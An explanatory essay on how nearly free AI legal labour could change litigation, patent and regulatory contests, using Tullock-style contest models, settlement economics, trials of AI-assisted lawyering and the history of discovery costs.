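# Courts, patents and regulation when both sides have nearly free AI labour

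## What do adversarial institutions rely on, and what does cheap AI labour change?

An adversarial institution makes decisions by hearing opposing parties, who each gather evidence and argue for their own side. Ordinary courts in the United States and England are the standard example. Patent offices work the same way when a company asks them to cancel a competitor's patent, and regulatory agencies come close when an industry and its critics file opposing comments on a proposed rule. The adjudicator, who may be a judge, jury, arbitrator, patent examiner or agency official, decides mostly from what the parties bring.

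The legal work that parties put into a case has always been expensive. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the median partner's rate at large American law firms was $1,050 an hour in 2024. AI systems can now do a growing part of that work very cheaply for both sides of the same case. Court procedure developed when lawyers were expensive, and some of it may depend on that cost in ways nobody wrote down.

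### Why let the parties investigate?

Each party usually knows more about the dispute than an official could learn in a reasonable time. Each also has money or liberty at stake, so it will look hard for facts that help its case and for flaws in the other side's account. The adjudicator can stay neutral until both have spoken, and the parties pay for most of the investigation.

Inquisitorial systems have the adjudicator do more of the investigating. In serious French criminal cases, an investigating magistrate collects evidence both for and against the suspect. In a German civil suit, the parties still state their claims and offer evidence, but the judge decides which witnesses to hear, does most of the questioning and usually picks the expert. Some American proceedings work similarly. At a Social Security disability hearing, no lawyer opposes the claimant, and the judge has to investigate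 the facts on both sides. The weak point of an inquisitorial system is the official, who may be overworked or may settle on a theory too early. Cheap labour for the parties probably affects such a system less, because the judge can refuse to take more evidence.

The adversarial method needs both parties to take part, and often one does not. Defendants respond to only 6% of debt collection suits in Los Angeles County, according to Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. When nobody responds, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court attorneys then spend about four minutes checking a file of about 55 pages against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which a debt buyer, a company that purchases unpaid debts, had won by default. In 4% they found defects that should have prevented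 judgment, such as a suit filed too late. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the award, and 32% had errors that called for an amended filing. The audit has no comparison group of contested cases, so it cannot show how many of these errors a defendant would have caught, though a late filing is among the first things a defence lawyer looks for.

### A lawsuit and its bills

Under the American rule, each party pays its own lawyers whether it wins or loses, though the winner can usually recover some minor costs, such as filing fees and transcripts. Some statutes and contracts provide for fee shifting, where one party, usually the loser, pays some of the other's legal costs. Fee shifting is the norm in England.

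Suppose a bakery blames an oven manufacturer for a fire and sues for $100,000. That sum is the stakes, the value that depends on who wins. The bakery begins by filing a complaint, a document setting out what it says happened and why the law entitles it to money. The federal filing fee is a few hundred dollars, so the main expense is the lawyer's time. The bakery may pay its lawyer by the hour, or the lawyer may cover the costs up front in return for a share of any winnings.

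The manufacturer can respond with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the bakery would have no valid claim even if every fact in the complaint were true. Nobody has to produce evidence yet, and each side pays only for its own brief.

If the case survives, discovery begins, and each party must hand over relevant documents and testimony on request. The bakery might ask for every internal email about the oven's thermostat. The manufacturer must then search its records, decide which emails the request covers, and hold back confidential exchanges with its lawyers, at its own expense. Curl and colleagues point out that the party holding the documents has to act as its adversary's agent while hoping to reveal as little as possible. The bakery pays to read what it receives. Both sides also pay for depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial.

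Expert evidence comes after discovery or alongside it. Each side hires its own fire engineer, pays for the tests and the report, and pays its lawyers to attack the other engineer's method. Either side may then move for summary judgment, asking the judge to decide without a trial because the evidence leaves no important fact in real dispute. These motions are expensive to write because the lawyers have to work through everything produced in discovery.

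Most suits end before trial, many by settlement, and only around one in a hundred federal civil cases reaches trial. At trial, the parties pay for lawyers and experts, while the public pays for the judge, jury and building. The loser can appeal. Appeal judges look mainly for legal errors in the existing record and seldom reopen the facts, but the winner has to pay a lawyer again to defend the result.

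The rules allow the bakery to sue over a $4,000 oven, but the legal bill stops it. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which patent cases worth less than $1 million typically cost $500,000 per side, so the two sides together could spend more than the amount in dispute.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, give this filter a simple form. A person with a claim can hire a lawyer, appear without one (as a pro se litigant) or drop the matter, and chooses whichever has the best expected payoff. Representing oneself beats dropping the claim when

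π_S · v ≥ (1 − a) · d

where v is the value of the claim, π_S the chance of winning alone, d the burden of drafting expressed in money, and a the share of that burden that AI removes. Take some invented numbers: a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person alone wins 30% of the time and faces a drafting burden worth $3,000. Without AI, people drop claims below $10,000, bring claims between $10,000 and about $23,300 themselves, and hire a lawyer for anything larger. If AI removes 90% of the drafting burden, the lower limit falls to $1,000 and the upper one rises to about $32,300. The claims between $1,000 and $10,000 are new business for the court. The model holds the chances of winning fixed, which is generous to AI if its drafts are bad and ungenerous if they are good.

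Cost also pushes people to settle. *Hyperlaw* (Thompson, 2026) sets out the standard reasoning that a plaintiff will accept anything above the expected award minus the cost of trial, and a defendant will pay anything up to the expected award plus the cost of trial. Suppose the bakery thinks it has a 60% chance of winning $100,000, the manufacturer puts that chance at 50%, and a trial would cost each of them $20,000. The bakery will take $40,000 or more and the manufacturer will pay up to $70,000, so they can settle for any amount in between. If a trial cost each of them only $2,000, the bakery would want at least $58,000 and the manufacturer would pay at most $52,000, so the same mild disagreement about the odds would send them to court.

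A similar test applies to requests and motions. Federal rules limit each side to ten depositions and each party to 25 written questions, unless the court or the other side agrees to more. They set no limit on the number of document requests, which must only meet a standard of proportionality (discovery has to be reasonable in relation to the needs and stakes of the case), and none on most kinds of motion. A motion with a one-in-twenty chance of ending the bakery's claim is worth perhaps $5,000 to the manufacturer, leaving aside the later fees it might save. A sensible client would not approve the motion if it cost $15,000 in lawyers' time, but would normally file it if it cost $150.

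### What "nearly free" means

AI can make legal work cheap for only one side. A debt buyer, for example, can use it to file thousands of suits against people who never respond, and Worledge and colleagues warn that filings may keep rising for this reason. This kind of imbalance is older than AI, and the usual proposal is to give the weaker side AI as well.

If AI makes legal work cheap for both parties, each can brief every plausible argument, read every document and answer every filing. This situation matters most for the future of adversarial institutions because equal access to AI does not remove it. The parties' total spending may not fall, even though the work is cheaper.

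However cheap AI becomes, real parties will stay computationally bounded, meaning that they can do only a feasible amount of computation and some problems remain out of reach. A party with unlimited computation could check every possible proof of a theorem up to any given length, or try every key to a cipher. The distinction matters for AI debate, a proposed method of supervision in which two AI systems argue opposite answers before a weaker judge, because some of the theory behind it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

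Even when both sides have all the drafting and research they want, true facts, witness testimony, physical evidence and time remain scarce. If the thermostat worked, no amount of briefing will produce an honest test showing that it failed. The baker who smelled smoke has one memory of that morning and can answer questions for only so many hours. An engineer can cut open the burnt thermostat only once. The judge's working day is no longer than before, and notice periods and trial dates still depend on the calendar.

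Human approval is also scarce. A lawyer has to sign a filing and take responsibility for it, and the client has to decide whether to accept an offer. Curl and colleagues say that laws against practising law without a licence may keep AI tools from advising consumers directly. Zhang and colleagues say that some corporate clients restrict their outside lawyers' use of AI.

### How cheap is legal work in late 2026?

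The best evidence on how AI affects lawyers' working time comes from randomised trials, most of them with students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), 60 law students at the University of Minnesota each completed four tasks in the summer of 2023: a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. The tasks they did with GPT-4 were chosen at random, and the graders did not know who had used it. AI cut the time by between 11.8% and 32.1%, depending on the task. Quality changed little, by between −0.07 and +0.24 points on a four-point scale. Where AI improved the work, the weakest students gained most, which matters in a contest where a lawyer's skill relative to the other side's counts for more than their absolute skill.

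Newer tools did better in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers. Each of the 127 students did two tasks with each tool and two with neither (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*). Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. Quality rose in four, mostly litigation work, but did not improve in the one contract-drafting task.

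In a third Minnesota trial, about 100 students worked on a problem in an unfamiliar area of law. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that one group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, while the other got it only for a final 20-minute revision. On the first task, combining five sources into a statement of the rule, the group with AI did 50% to 70% better and finished sooner, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. But in the revision round, some students with strong drafts made them worse.

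Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, describes a trial in which the economist David Autor and six Google researchers followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Access to an AI drafting assistant raised the quality of drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after ninety, as judged by attorneys who did not know who had used it. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished the full protocol. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that when the lawyers later worked unaided, senior lawyers who had used AI showed better judgment than those who had not, while juniors showed no average gain.

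AI can also speed up adjudicators' work. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for checking default judgments and tested it with 66 law students, who were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate with it than without it.

These gains don't make labour nearly free. A productivity gain of 130% means 2.3 times as much work per hour, which cuts the hours for a given job by a little over half. But in these trials a person did each task with AI at hand, so the time couldn't fall below what that person needed to read and type. The trials also used models that are now well out of date. The premise of nearly free labour is about AI agents that do the whole job, and the evidence on those comes from tests of the models themselves.

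The evaluation group METR runs the best-known of these tests, which grade each task by how long it takes a person. The length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results, and its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found some abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Coding is a favourable case because a computer can often check whether the result works. The models did less well on tasks that call for judgment, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where they fell short of people. A legal brief involves both kinds of task, since a program can check whether a cited case exists but can hardly check whether the argument will persuade.

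AI has improved quickly in tests of legal work, from a low start. Zhang and colleagues report that on a benchmark of complete legal assignments from the legal-AI company Harvey, the best model met every requirement on about 7% of tasks in May 2026 and 25% in October. (They work for a company that makes competing benchmarks, though an outside evaluator ran the October test.) In a separate evaluation of the same benchmark, the best model met about 83% of the individual requirements. So a party can already get a mostly correct draft of almost any legal document for very little money, but it still has to pay a lawyer to find the errors.

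## Does cheaper legal work lower what the two sides spend?

A party's legal bill is the price of legal work multiplied by the amount done, and AI changes both. Economists study the amount with contest models, in which each side chooses how much legal work to do, knowing that the other side is doing the same. In the simplest of these models, a 99% fall in the price of legal work leaves each side's bill unchanged. Some fairly small changes to the assumptions make the bill fall sharply, and others make it grow.

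### A lawsuit as a contest

A contest success function is a formula that turns the two sides' efforts into each side's chance of winning. The most common one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If the sides put in efforts x₁ and x₂, side 1 wins with probability

p₁ = x₁^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r)

The number r measures how strongly effort affects the result. When r is 0, effort makes no difference and each side wins half the time. When r is 1, a side that does twice as much work as its opponent wins two times in three, and when r is 2 it wins four times in five.

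Let V be the stakes and c the cost of one unit of work, the same for both sides. Side 1 chooses x₁ to make V·p₁ − c·x₁ as large as possible, so it keeps adding work until the last unit is worth just what it costs:

V · r · x₁^(r−1) · x₂^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r)² = c

The other side solves the same problem. A defendant is trying to avoid losing V rather than to win it, but an extra unit of work is worth the same either way. Since the sides are alike, x₁ = x₂ = x, and the left-hand side simplifies to rV/(4x). Each side therefore does rV/(4c) units of work at c per unit and spends rV/4, which doesn't depend on the cost of a unit.

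In a $1 million dispute with r = 1, if an hour of a lawyer's work costs $500, each side buys 500 hours and spends $250,000. If AI does an hour's worth of the same work for $5, each side buys 50,000 hours' worth, again spends $250,000, and still wins half the time.

This happens because a side's chance of winning depends only on how much work it does relative to the other side. In an even contest with r = 1, doing 1% more work raises that chance by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $2,500. Each side therefore adds work until another 1% would cost $2,500, which happens when its bill reaches $250,000, whatever a unit of work costs.

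### When only one side has AI

If the sides pay different prices, c₁ and c₂, and r is 1, each side ends up spending

V · c₁ · c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)²

and side 1 wins with probability c₂/(c₁ + c₂). The two bills are equal because each side's effort is inversely proportional to its price. At $5 against $500, the cheaper side wins about 99% of the time and each side spends about $9,800. That buys roughly 1,960 units of work for one and 20 for the other. The side without AI doesn't fight harder to catch up, since every step would cost it a hundred times as much.

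When only one side has AI, total spending falls from $500,000 to about $19,600. Giving AI to the other side raises the total back to $500,000, but still leaves that side much better off. Without AI, it spent $9,800 on a 1% chance of winning that was worth about $9,900, so it was only about $100 better off than if it had given up. With AI, it spends $250,000 for an even chance at $1 million, an expected net gain of $250,000. Its opponent's expected gain drops from about $980,000 to $250,000.

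### When the bill falls, and when it rises

In Tullock's formula, going from 25,000 units to 50,000 is just as useful as going from 250 to 500. That is hard to believe for most lawsuits. In a contract dispute with forty relevant emails and two arguable clauses, each side runs out of useful work fairly soon.

Suppose 500 units of legal work cover every useful document and argument, and further work has no effect on the judge. At $500 a unit, this limit changes nothing, because each side was already doing 500 units. At $5 a unit, each side still does 500 units, and its bill drops from $250,000 to $2,500. Once both sides reach the limit, further price cuts reduce their spending proportionally.

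Spending can also go the other way. Suppose the adjudicator starts with some impression of each side, from the complaint, the law or common sense, that counts for as much as k units of work. Side 1 then wins with probability

p₁ = (x₁ + k) / (x₁ + x₂ + 2k)

The same steps as before give an effort of V/(4c) − k, and so a bill of V/4 − ck, which rises as c falls. With k = 400, each side in the $1 million case does 100 units at $500 and spends $50,000. At $5 it does 49,600 units and spends $248,000. When work is expensive, it is hardly worth trying to shift the judge's first impression. In this version, the case value below which neither side does any work falls from $800,000 at the old price to $8,000 at the new one.

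Real cases may well have both features. If k stays at 400 and effort stops mattering at 5,000 units, each side's bill rises from $50,000 to a peak of about $231,000 as the price of a unit of work falls from $500 to about $46. The bill then falls to $25,000 when a unit costs $5. If courts are like this, moderately cheap labour produces higher bills than either expensive or nearly free labour, and evidence from the early years of AI would be a poor guide to later years.

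Comparing legal bills in small and large cases gives a rough test of which version applies. Katz points out in *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* (1988) that effort depends only on the ratio of stakes to costs. Cutting the price of work by 99% therefore has the same effect on effort as multiplying the stakes by a hundred, so a $1 million case with AI should cost each side one hundredth of what an otherwise similar $100 million case costs today. Suppose the $1 million case now costs each side $250,000. If the $100 million case now costs $25 million a side, AI will save nothing. If it costs $5 million a side, the bill in the small case will fall to $50,000. Legal bills probably grow more slowly than the stakes, which would suggest some saving, but similar cases of such different sizes are hard to find.

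### Merits, luck and the best case

Nothing so far depends on who is in the right. Katz builds the contest up from a judge's decision, in which the plaintiff wins if

P + M > D + S·u

P and D are the number of arguments each side's research produces, and M is the merits, measured as the number of arguments the plaintiff starts with or lacks. The last term is luck, where u is a random draw and S sets how much it matters. If each doubling of work adds the same number of arguments, and luck follows the logistic distribution, a standard bell-like curve, this rule becomes Tullock's formula with the merits added. The exponent r is then the productivity of research divided by S. In close cases, a judge who is less swayed by luck gives the parties more reason to spend, so reforms that reduce the role of luck could raise spending.

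Katz finds that in equilibrium only the underdog's extra work provokes the other side to do more, although lawyers often say that spending by either side has this effect. The underdog's extra work makes the case closer, so the favourite does more too. When the favourite does more, the case becomes more lopsided and the underdog cuts back. This is why the party without AI in the example above did 20 units of work rather than 500.

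Katz also shows that when costs fall equally for both sides, both do more work, but their odds of winning can still change. The odds improve for the side whose returns from further research diminish more slowly. In a suit over a faulty oven, the buyer may have a hundred thousand of the manufacturer's emails to search, while the manufacturer relies mostly on one safety certificate. Cheaper searching will probably help the buyer more.

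Farmer and Pecorino put the merits into Tullock's formula directly in a 1999 model. Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim (2015), in *Rent-Seeking and Litigation*, use the same set-up, in which a number μ multiplies the plaintiff's effort:

p = μ·x₁^r / (μ·x₁^r + x₂^r)

Both sides still do the same amount of work, so the plaintiff wins with probability μ/(1 + μ). Each side spends rμV/(1 + μ)², which again does not depend on the price of work. With μ = 4 and r = 1, the plaintiff wins 80% of the time and each side spends $160,000 on the $1 million case, compared with $250,000 when the merits are even.

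The size of r also determines whether both sides take part. Carbonara and colleagues show that both always do if r is 1 or less, but above 1, a party with a weak enough case does better by staying out. At r = 1.5, a plaintiff with less than a one-in-three chance doesn't sue, because the defendant can credibly spend enough to make suing pointless. At r = 2 with even merits, each side spends half the amount in dispute, so together they spend all of it. Curl and colleagues cite a patent survey that found typical costs of $500,000 a side in cases worth less than $1 million. That would imply an r of 2 or more if the parties cared only about the award, but they probably also cared about how a ruling would affect the patent's value against other companies.

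In the extreme case, luck plays no part and the better case always wins. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (2000), in *Comparative Analysis of Litigation Systems*, model this as an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and only the highest bidder gets the prize. Their example is a custody battle between two parents who both work and both get on well with the child, so the court can judge only how well each side presents its case. Each parent knows how much winning is worth to them but not how much it is worth to the other. Because better lawyers make a better case, the parent who spends more always wins, even though the court never makes a mistake about whose case is better.

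Suppose each party is equally likely to value winning at any amount between zero and $1 million, and each pays its own lawyers. A party that values winning at $1 million spends $500,000, one that values it at $500,000 spends $125,000, and the average is about $167,000 per party. The model gives these amounts for any relationship between spending and quality, as long as more money buys a better case and the relationship is the same for both sides. So if AI makes every dollar buy a hundred times as much legal work, both cases get better and neither party saves anything.

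### Why a costlier forum can be cheaper

In these models the level of costs often doesn't matter, but the way costs rise with extra work does. Deffains, Demougin and Desrieux (2016), in *Choosing ADR or Litigation*, compare courts with alternative dispute resolution, which includes mediation and arbitration. They assume that a given amount of effective argument always costs more in court, because of the formal procedure, and also that costs rise more steeply there. In their model the variable cost of producing an amount e of argument is proportional to e^φ, where a larger φ means a steeper rise. With equal merits, each side's variable spending comes to

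V / (4φ)

When φ is 1, every unit of argument costs the same and the formula gives V/4, as before. Doubling the amount of argument multiplies its cost by four when φ is 2 and by sixteen when φ is 4.

In a $100,000 dispute where φ is 2 in arbitration and 4 in court, and court adds a fixed cost of $2,000 a side, arbitration costs each party $12,500 and court costs each $8,250. Any given amount of argument is more expensive in court, but the parties buy so much less of it that they spend less overall. Deffains and colleagues call the forum where the parties spend less "procedurally efficient", a term that refers only to cost. The court is less accurate, because the parties argue less and so leave more to chance. A side whose claim has four times the merit of the other's wins about 67% of the time in this arbitration and 59% in this court.

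AI may change how steeply costs rise with the amount of work, as well as their level. A law firm that wants twice as much work by Friday has to pull people off other cases, pay overtime and brief lawyers who are new to the case, so its costs rise steeply. A company running AI agents can add another thousand at the same price per agent. In the $1 million case, reducing the steepness from φ = 4 to φ = 1 would raise each side's spending from $62,500 to $250,000, however low the price per unit of work. Comparing today's large and small cases would miss this effect, because people staff both.

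### Does cheap litigation mean more trials?

All of this assumes that the parties are going to fight the case out. Most settle, for the same reason that the bakery and the oven manufacturer could when a trial was expensive. Abramowicz (2025), in *Law's Cost Disease*, applies that reasoning to AI. A case goes to trial when

(p_P − p_D) · V > C_P + C_D

Here p_P and p_D are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win, and C_P and C_D are what a trial would cost each side. In the $1 million case, if p_P is 0.6 and p_D is 0.5, the two sides' estimates of the expected award differ by $100,000. They settle if a trial would cost them $500,000 in total, but go to trial if it would cost them $5,000.

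At the old price of $500 a unit, 500 units of work a side cost $500,000 altogether. At $5 a unit, the same work costs $5,000. But in the pure contest each side increases its work to 50,000 units, so a trial still costs them $500,000 and they still settle. Two common predictions about cheap legal work are that the parties will escalate until they have spent the savings and that many more cases will reach trial. These can't both hold in full for the same case, because escalation keeps trials expensive enough that the parties settle. For many more cases to reach trial, something, such as a ceiling on useful work, has to stop the parties from spending what they save.

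Abramowicz expects cheaper litigation to lead to more trials. He argues that both sides will bargain harder, and that defendants with strong cases will be less willing to pay off weak claims just to avoid legal fees. His simulation gives each party a noisy signal of how strong the case is, and the case is litigated if their estimates are far enough apart. At baseline, 6.2% of disputes are litigated. Halving the cost of litigation multiplies that share by 2.3, though the multiplier ranges from 1.0 to 3.4 as he varies the noise and the share of defendants who are truly liable. He doesn't claim to know which setting is closest to reality. He also takes the cost of each case as given, so neither side in the simulation can choose to spend more.

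Even so, total spending depends on the multiplier. If each case costs half as much and there are 2.3 times as many, total spending rises by 15%. At the bottom of Abramowicz's range, total spending halves, and at the top it rises by 70%. An increase in cases can therefore cancel out the savings on each one, even without an arms race. Baye and colleagues find a similar trade-off between rules on who pays the lawyers. The rules that make each trial cheaper also make suing more attractive.

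### Would a shared forecast settle the case?

AI might shrink the disagreement in the settlement condition as well as the costs. If both parties gave the same file to the same model and accepted its forecast, p_P and p_D would be equal, and any positive cost of trial would be enough reason to settle. This would be true even if the forecast were inaccurate.

When a trial is cheap, the two sides will settle only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning are very close. If a trial over $1 million costs them $500,000 between them, they can still settle when their estimates are up to 50 percentage points apart. If it costs $5,000, a gap of more than half a point is enough to send them to court. Any excess optimism on either side, or any fact that only one side knows, is likely to produce a bigger gap than that.

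The parties also won't naturally give a model the same file. Before discovery, each has documents and witnesses that the other hasn't seen, and a party may keep its best evidence for trial. Abramowicz notes that small differences in how someone summarises a case can shift a language model's prediction of how a court will rule. The plaintiff's and defendant's lawyers will write different summaries. Whichever side gets the worse forecast can also try another model, or decide that its own lawyer knows the judge better.

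Forecasts should still help in routine disputes with good records of past outcomes, such as minor injury claims, where much of the disagreement comes from one side not knowing what such cases are usually worth. They will help less where the parties disagree about facts only one of them knows. Some parties also want things a payment can't give them, such as a precedent or a public finding that they were right.

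### The argument that outcomes will stay expensive

Curl and colleagues made the best-known version of the escalation argument in February 2026. They distinguish between a lawyer's inputs (hours, talent and software), outputs (motions, briefs and contracts) and outcomes (a dispute resolved or a right protected). Clients pay for outcomes, while AI makes outputs cheaper. The outcome of an adversarial case depends on how good each side's work is relative to the other's, so when both sides become more productive, "the competitive equilibrium simply shifts upward", and each needs more and better work to get the same result. Hourly billing adds to the escalation, because a law firm earns more from a longer fight. Their main historical example is discovery, where they argue that digital tools did not bring the savings one might have expected.

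This is very close to the pure contest, in which the parties do a hundred times as much work and end up with the same odds and the same bill. Curl and colleagues add that lawyers do some work mainly to cost the opponent money, since the side facing higher costs tends to settle on worse terms. If each unit of work by one side also forces the other to do h units of reply that don't improve the replying side's chances, each side's bill becomes (1 + h)·rV/4. With r and h both equal to 1, the two sides together spend the $1 million they are fighting over, again at any price per unit.

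The argument has limits, some of which Curl and colleagues point out. There is a limit to how complicated legal doctrines are, and courts often set page limits, so the two sides may stop escalating in some kinds of case. If the price of every legal task falls nearly to zero, the amount of work produced may not grow fast enough to absorb the savings, and then the scarce resource is the time that judges, lawyers and clients need to understand the work. Some legal services, such as estate planning, involve no opponent, so clients should pay less for them.

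Contracts fall in between. Curl and colleagues report that merger agreements grew from 35 single-spaced pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. The legal scholar John Coates, whom they cite, thinks the extra pages were a valuable response to new legal risks. If he is right, some of what looks like an arms race is better work, and the same could be true of some litigation. The contest model doesn't separate the two, because its only outcome is who wins.

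A more serious objection is that Curl and colleagues' reasoning starts with two sides that both have lawyers, and many people have none. They themselves report that more than 70% of defendants in debt collection suits lose by default. For someone who would otherwise do nothing, an AI system that produces a mediocre answer to the complaint is a large improvement, even if the creditor then works harder.

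Suppose a debt buyer sues for $4,000, and getting a lawyer to take the case costs the defendant $1,500 before any useful work begins. The defendant would expect to lose $4,500 by fighting: half the debt on average, $1,000 on the contest itself and the $1,500 initial cost. Not responding costs $4,000, so the defendant doesn't respond. If AI cuts the initial cost to $50, fighting costs $3,050 on average, and the defendant is $950 better off than before. The creditor, who used to collect $4,000 for almost no work, now expects to collect $2,000 and spends $1,000 to get it. The two sides' combined legal spending has risen from nearly nothing to more than $2,000 on a $4,000 debt. So Curl and colleagues can be right that litigation as a whole gets no cheaper, even though the defendant who had no lawyer is better off. Whether the change is good overall depends a lot on how many of these defendants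 owe the money.

People without lawyers seem to have begun using AI in this way. Law360's *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases* (2026) quotes Ed Walters of the legal software company Clio, who thinks AI is making it easier for them to file lawsuits. The rules on who may give legal advice may make it harder for AI to help them defend one. New York has a form that lets people answer a debt suit by ticking boxes, but one box is for "laches", a defence few people have heard of, based on the other side's unreasonable delay. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form, but worried that the state would treat this as practising law without a licence, so it asked a federal court for protection. The judge granted it, but as Curl and colleagues recount, an appeals court threw out the order because the judge had applied the wrong First Amendment test. It is just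 as uncertain whether an AI system could lawfully explain the same box.

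## What did digital documents do to the cost of discovery?

Lawyers have already seen the cost of handling documents fall over a long period. Photocopiers made documents cheap to copy, email made them cheap to send, and software made them cheap to search. In a pure contest, where the parties respond to cheaper work by doing more of it, none of this should have saved them money. Curl and colleagues interpret the history this way, but they warn that the evidence is too limited to show what digitisation caused.

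The history of digital documents is hard to use as a test of how AI will affect discovery costs because it includes two different changes. From about 1960 to 2005, documents multiplied, but a lawyer still had to look at each one, so the parties had more work to do at the same cost per document. Software that could do much of this review arrived only around 2010. Only the second change resembles AI, and there is much less data on it.

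### From photostats to backup tapes

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure of 1938 gave American litigants broad rights to question each other before trial, which they at first used mostly for depositions. Elliott (2018), in *How We Got Here*, recalls a judge telling him that even in a complex antitrust case of the 1960s, lawyers would typically send out four or five documents for copying. Until 1970, a party also had to show good cause and get the court's permission to obtain its opponent's documents.

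Xerox began selling its office copier in 1959, and the rulemakers dropped the permission requirement in 1970. By 1978 the federal manual for complex cases recommended that parties begin with a broad exchange of documents. Parties in large cases came to exchange thousands of documents, and sometimes millions.

In *Oppenheimer Fund v. Sanders* (1978), the Supreme Court set the rule that the party answering a discovery request is presumed to bear the expense, although a judge may order otherwise. The case was about the cost of notifying the members of a class action, and the Court discussed discovery only as an analogy. Elliott complains that the Court never explained when a judge should order otherwise, so in practice the answering party nearly always pays.

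Rulemakers added a proportionality requirement in 1983, before most offices had email. *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* brought email to the attention of American lawyers. Laura Zubulake, a saleswoman suing the bank for sex discrimination, asked for messages that survived only on backup tapes. In 2003 Judge Shira Scheindlin had UBS restore five tapes as a test, which cost about $19,000. Restoring and searching the rest would cost about $166,000, and having lawyers review the results another $108,000. Scheindlin made Zubulake pay a quarter of the cost of restoring and searching the tapes but none of the cost of review, reasoning that a party always pays to review its own documents once they are in readable form. UBS employees were later found to have deleted relevant emails. Scheindlin told the jury it could assume that the missing messages would have hurt the bank, and in 2005 the jury awarded Zubulake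 $29 million. After that, any company expecting a lawsuit had a strong reason to keep everything.

In 2006 the rulemakers added electronic records to the discovery rules. A party no longer had to search sources that were too burdensome or expensive to reach, such as old tapes, unless the judge found good cause. The judge could also make the other side contribute to the cost. In 2015 the rulemakers moved proportionality into the definition of what a party may request. A request must now be proportional to the needs of the case, judged by the importance of the issues, the amount in dispute, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the discovery would help, and whether its burden outweighs its likely benefit.

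Scholars disagree about how much this restrains anyone. Moss (2009) argued that judges cannot apply proportionality effectively, and that it fails to stop excessive discovery while blocking discovery that good cases need. Engstrom and Gelbach (2021), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, note that the 2015 amendment changed few of the operative words but by most accounts had a substantial effect.

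### Asking for too much and handing over too much

In 1989 John Setear, then an analyst at the research organisation RAND, distinguished between making a discovery request to learn something and making one to force the opponent to spend money answering. He called the second the "impositional" benefit. If a request costs $500 to write and $50,000 to answer, the party that receives it would rather settle for $40,000 than comply, even if the documents would show that it did nothing wrong.

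Judge Frank Easterbrook took up the idea the same year in an article, "Discovery as Abuse". He argued mainly that a judge can't tell a request meant to gain leverage from one meant to find evidence, because both may ask for exactly the same files and only the lawyer knows the purpose. The threat of punishment is therefore weak. According to the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, Easterbrook also noted that a court in continental Europe can wait for the plaintiff to prove one issue before opening the next. American parties usually investigate every issue before the trial starts, including those the trial will never reach.

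The party that receives a request can also impose costs by burying the useful pages among useless ones. Curl and colleagues retell a story in which one side printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper that was hard to read and made the opposing lawyers feel sick.

A party answering a discovery request has to review its own files, because some are confidential and it won't let an opponent do the job. The side with more documents is therefore an easier target for requests meant to run up costs. A bank with ten million emails can't do much to retaliate against a former employee with a few hundred. Two companies of similar size can each threaten the other, which may restrain both. Setear compared their position to nuclear deterrence. Easterbrook nevertheless thought that most of the abuse happened in big cases between rich opponents, since people of modest means are rarely involved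 in cases with many documents.

It is hard to know how often discovery costs decide a case. Elliott reports that a senior General Electric lawyer told a 2012 conference that avoiding these costs drove 90% of the company's settlement decisions. General Electric had an interest in saying so, but the incentive to settle is simple enough that the true figure is unlikely to be trivial.

Cheap review weakens this tactic. If software can answer a $50,000 request for $500, the requesting side can threaten only a $500 expense. To impose the original cost, it would have to ask for a hundred times as many documents, and no company has an unlimited supply of relevant files. Cheap review also makes it harder to bury evidence in a mass of documents, because software doesn't get tired.

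### The companies' figures

The most quoted figures for rising costs come from the *Litigation Cost Survey of Major Companies*, which Lawyers for Civil Justice (2010) and two other groups, one of them part of the US Chamber of Commerce, presented to the federal rulemakers. All three groups represent business interests and were asking for narrower discovery, paid for by the requesting party. A research centre at Northwestern University ran the survey, which went to the 200 largest American companies, and 37 answered at least part of it.

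Average spending on outside litigation costs, not counting settlements and judgments, rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. The first average covers only 20 companies and the second only 36. Among the 20 that reported throughout, the average rose more, to $140 million. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same period, so those companies' real spending rose by roughly 70%.

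These totals cover all litigation and don't show what discovery contributed. (The survey's threshold of $250,000 in legal fees applied to other parts of it, although Curl and colleagues describe these totals as covering cases above that threshold.) The discovery data are much patchier. In "major" cases, those that cost more than $250,000, the average discovery bill was about $489,000 in 2004, when 15 companies answered, and $622,000 in 2008, when 20 did. It reached $3 million in a year in between, when only four companies answered. Outside legal fees per major case hardly changed, while the number of such cases per company rose from about 18 to 24, so at least some of the increase in spending came from having more lawsuits.

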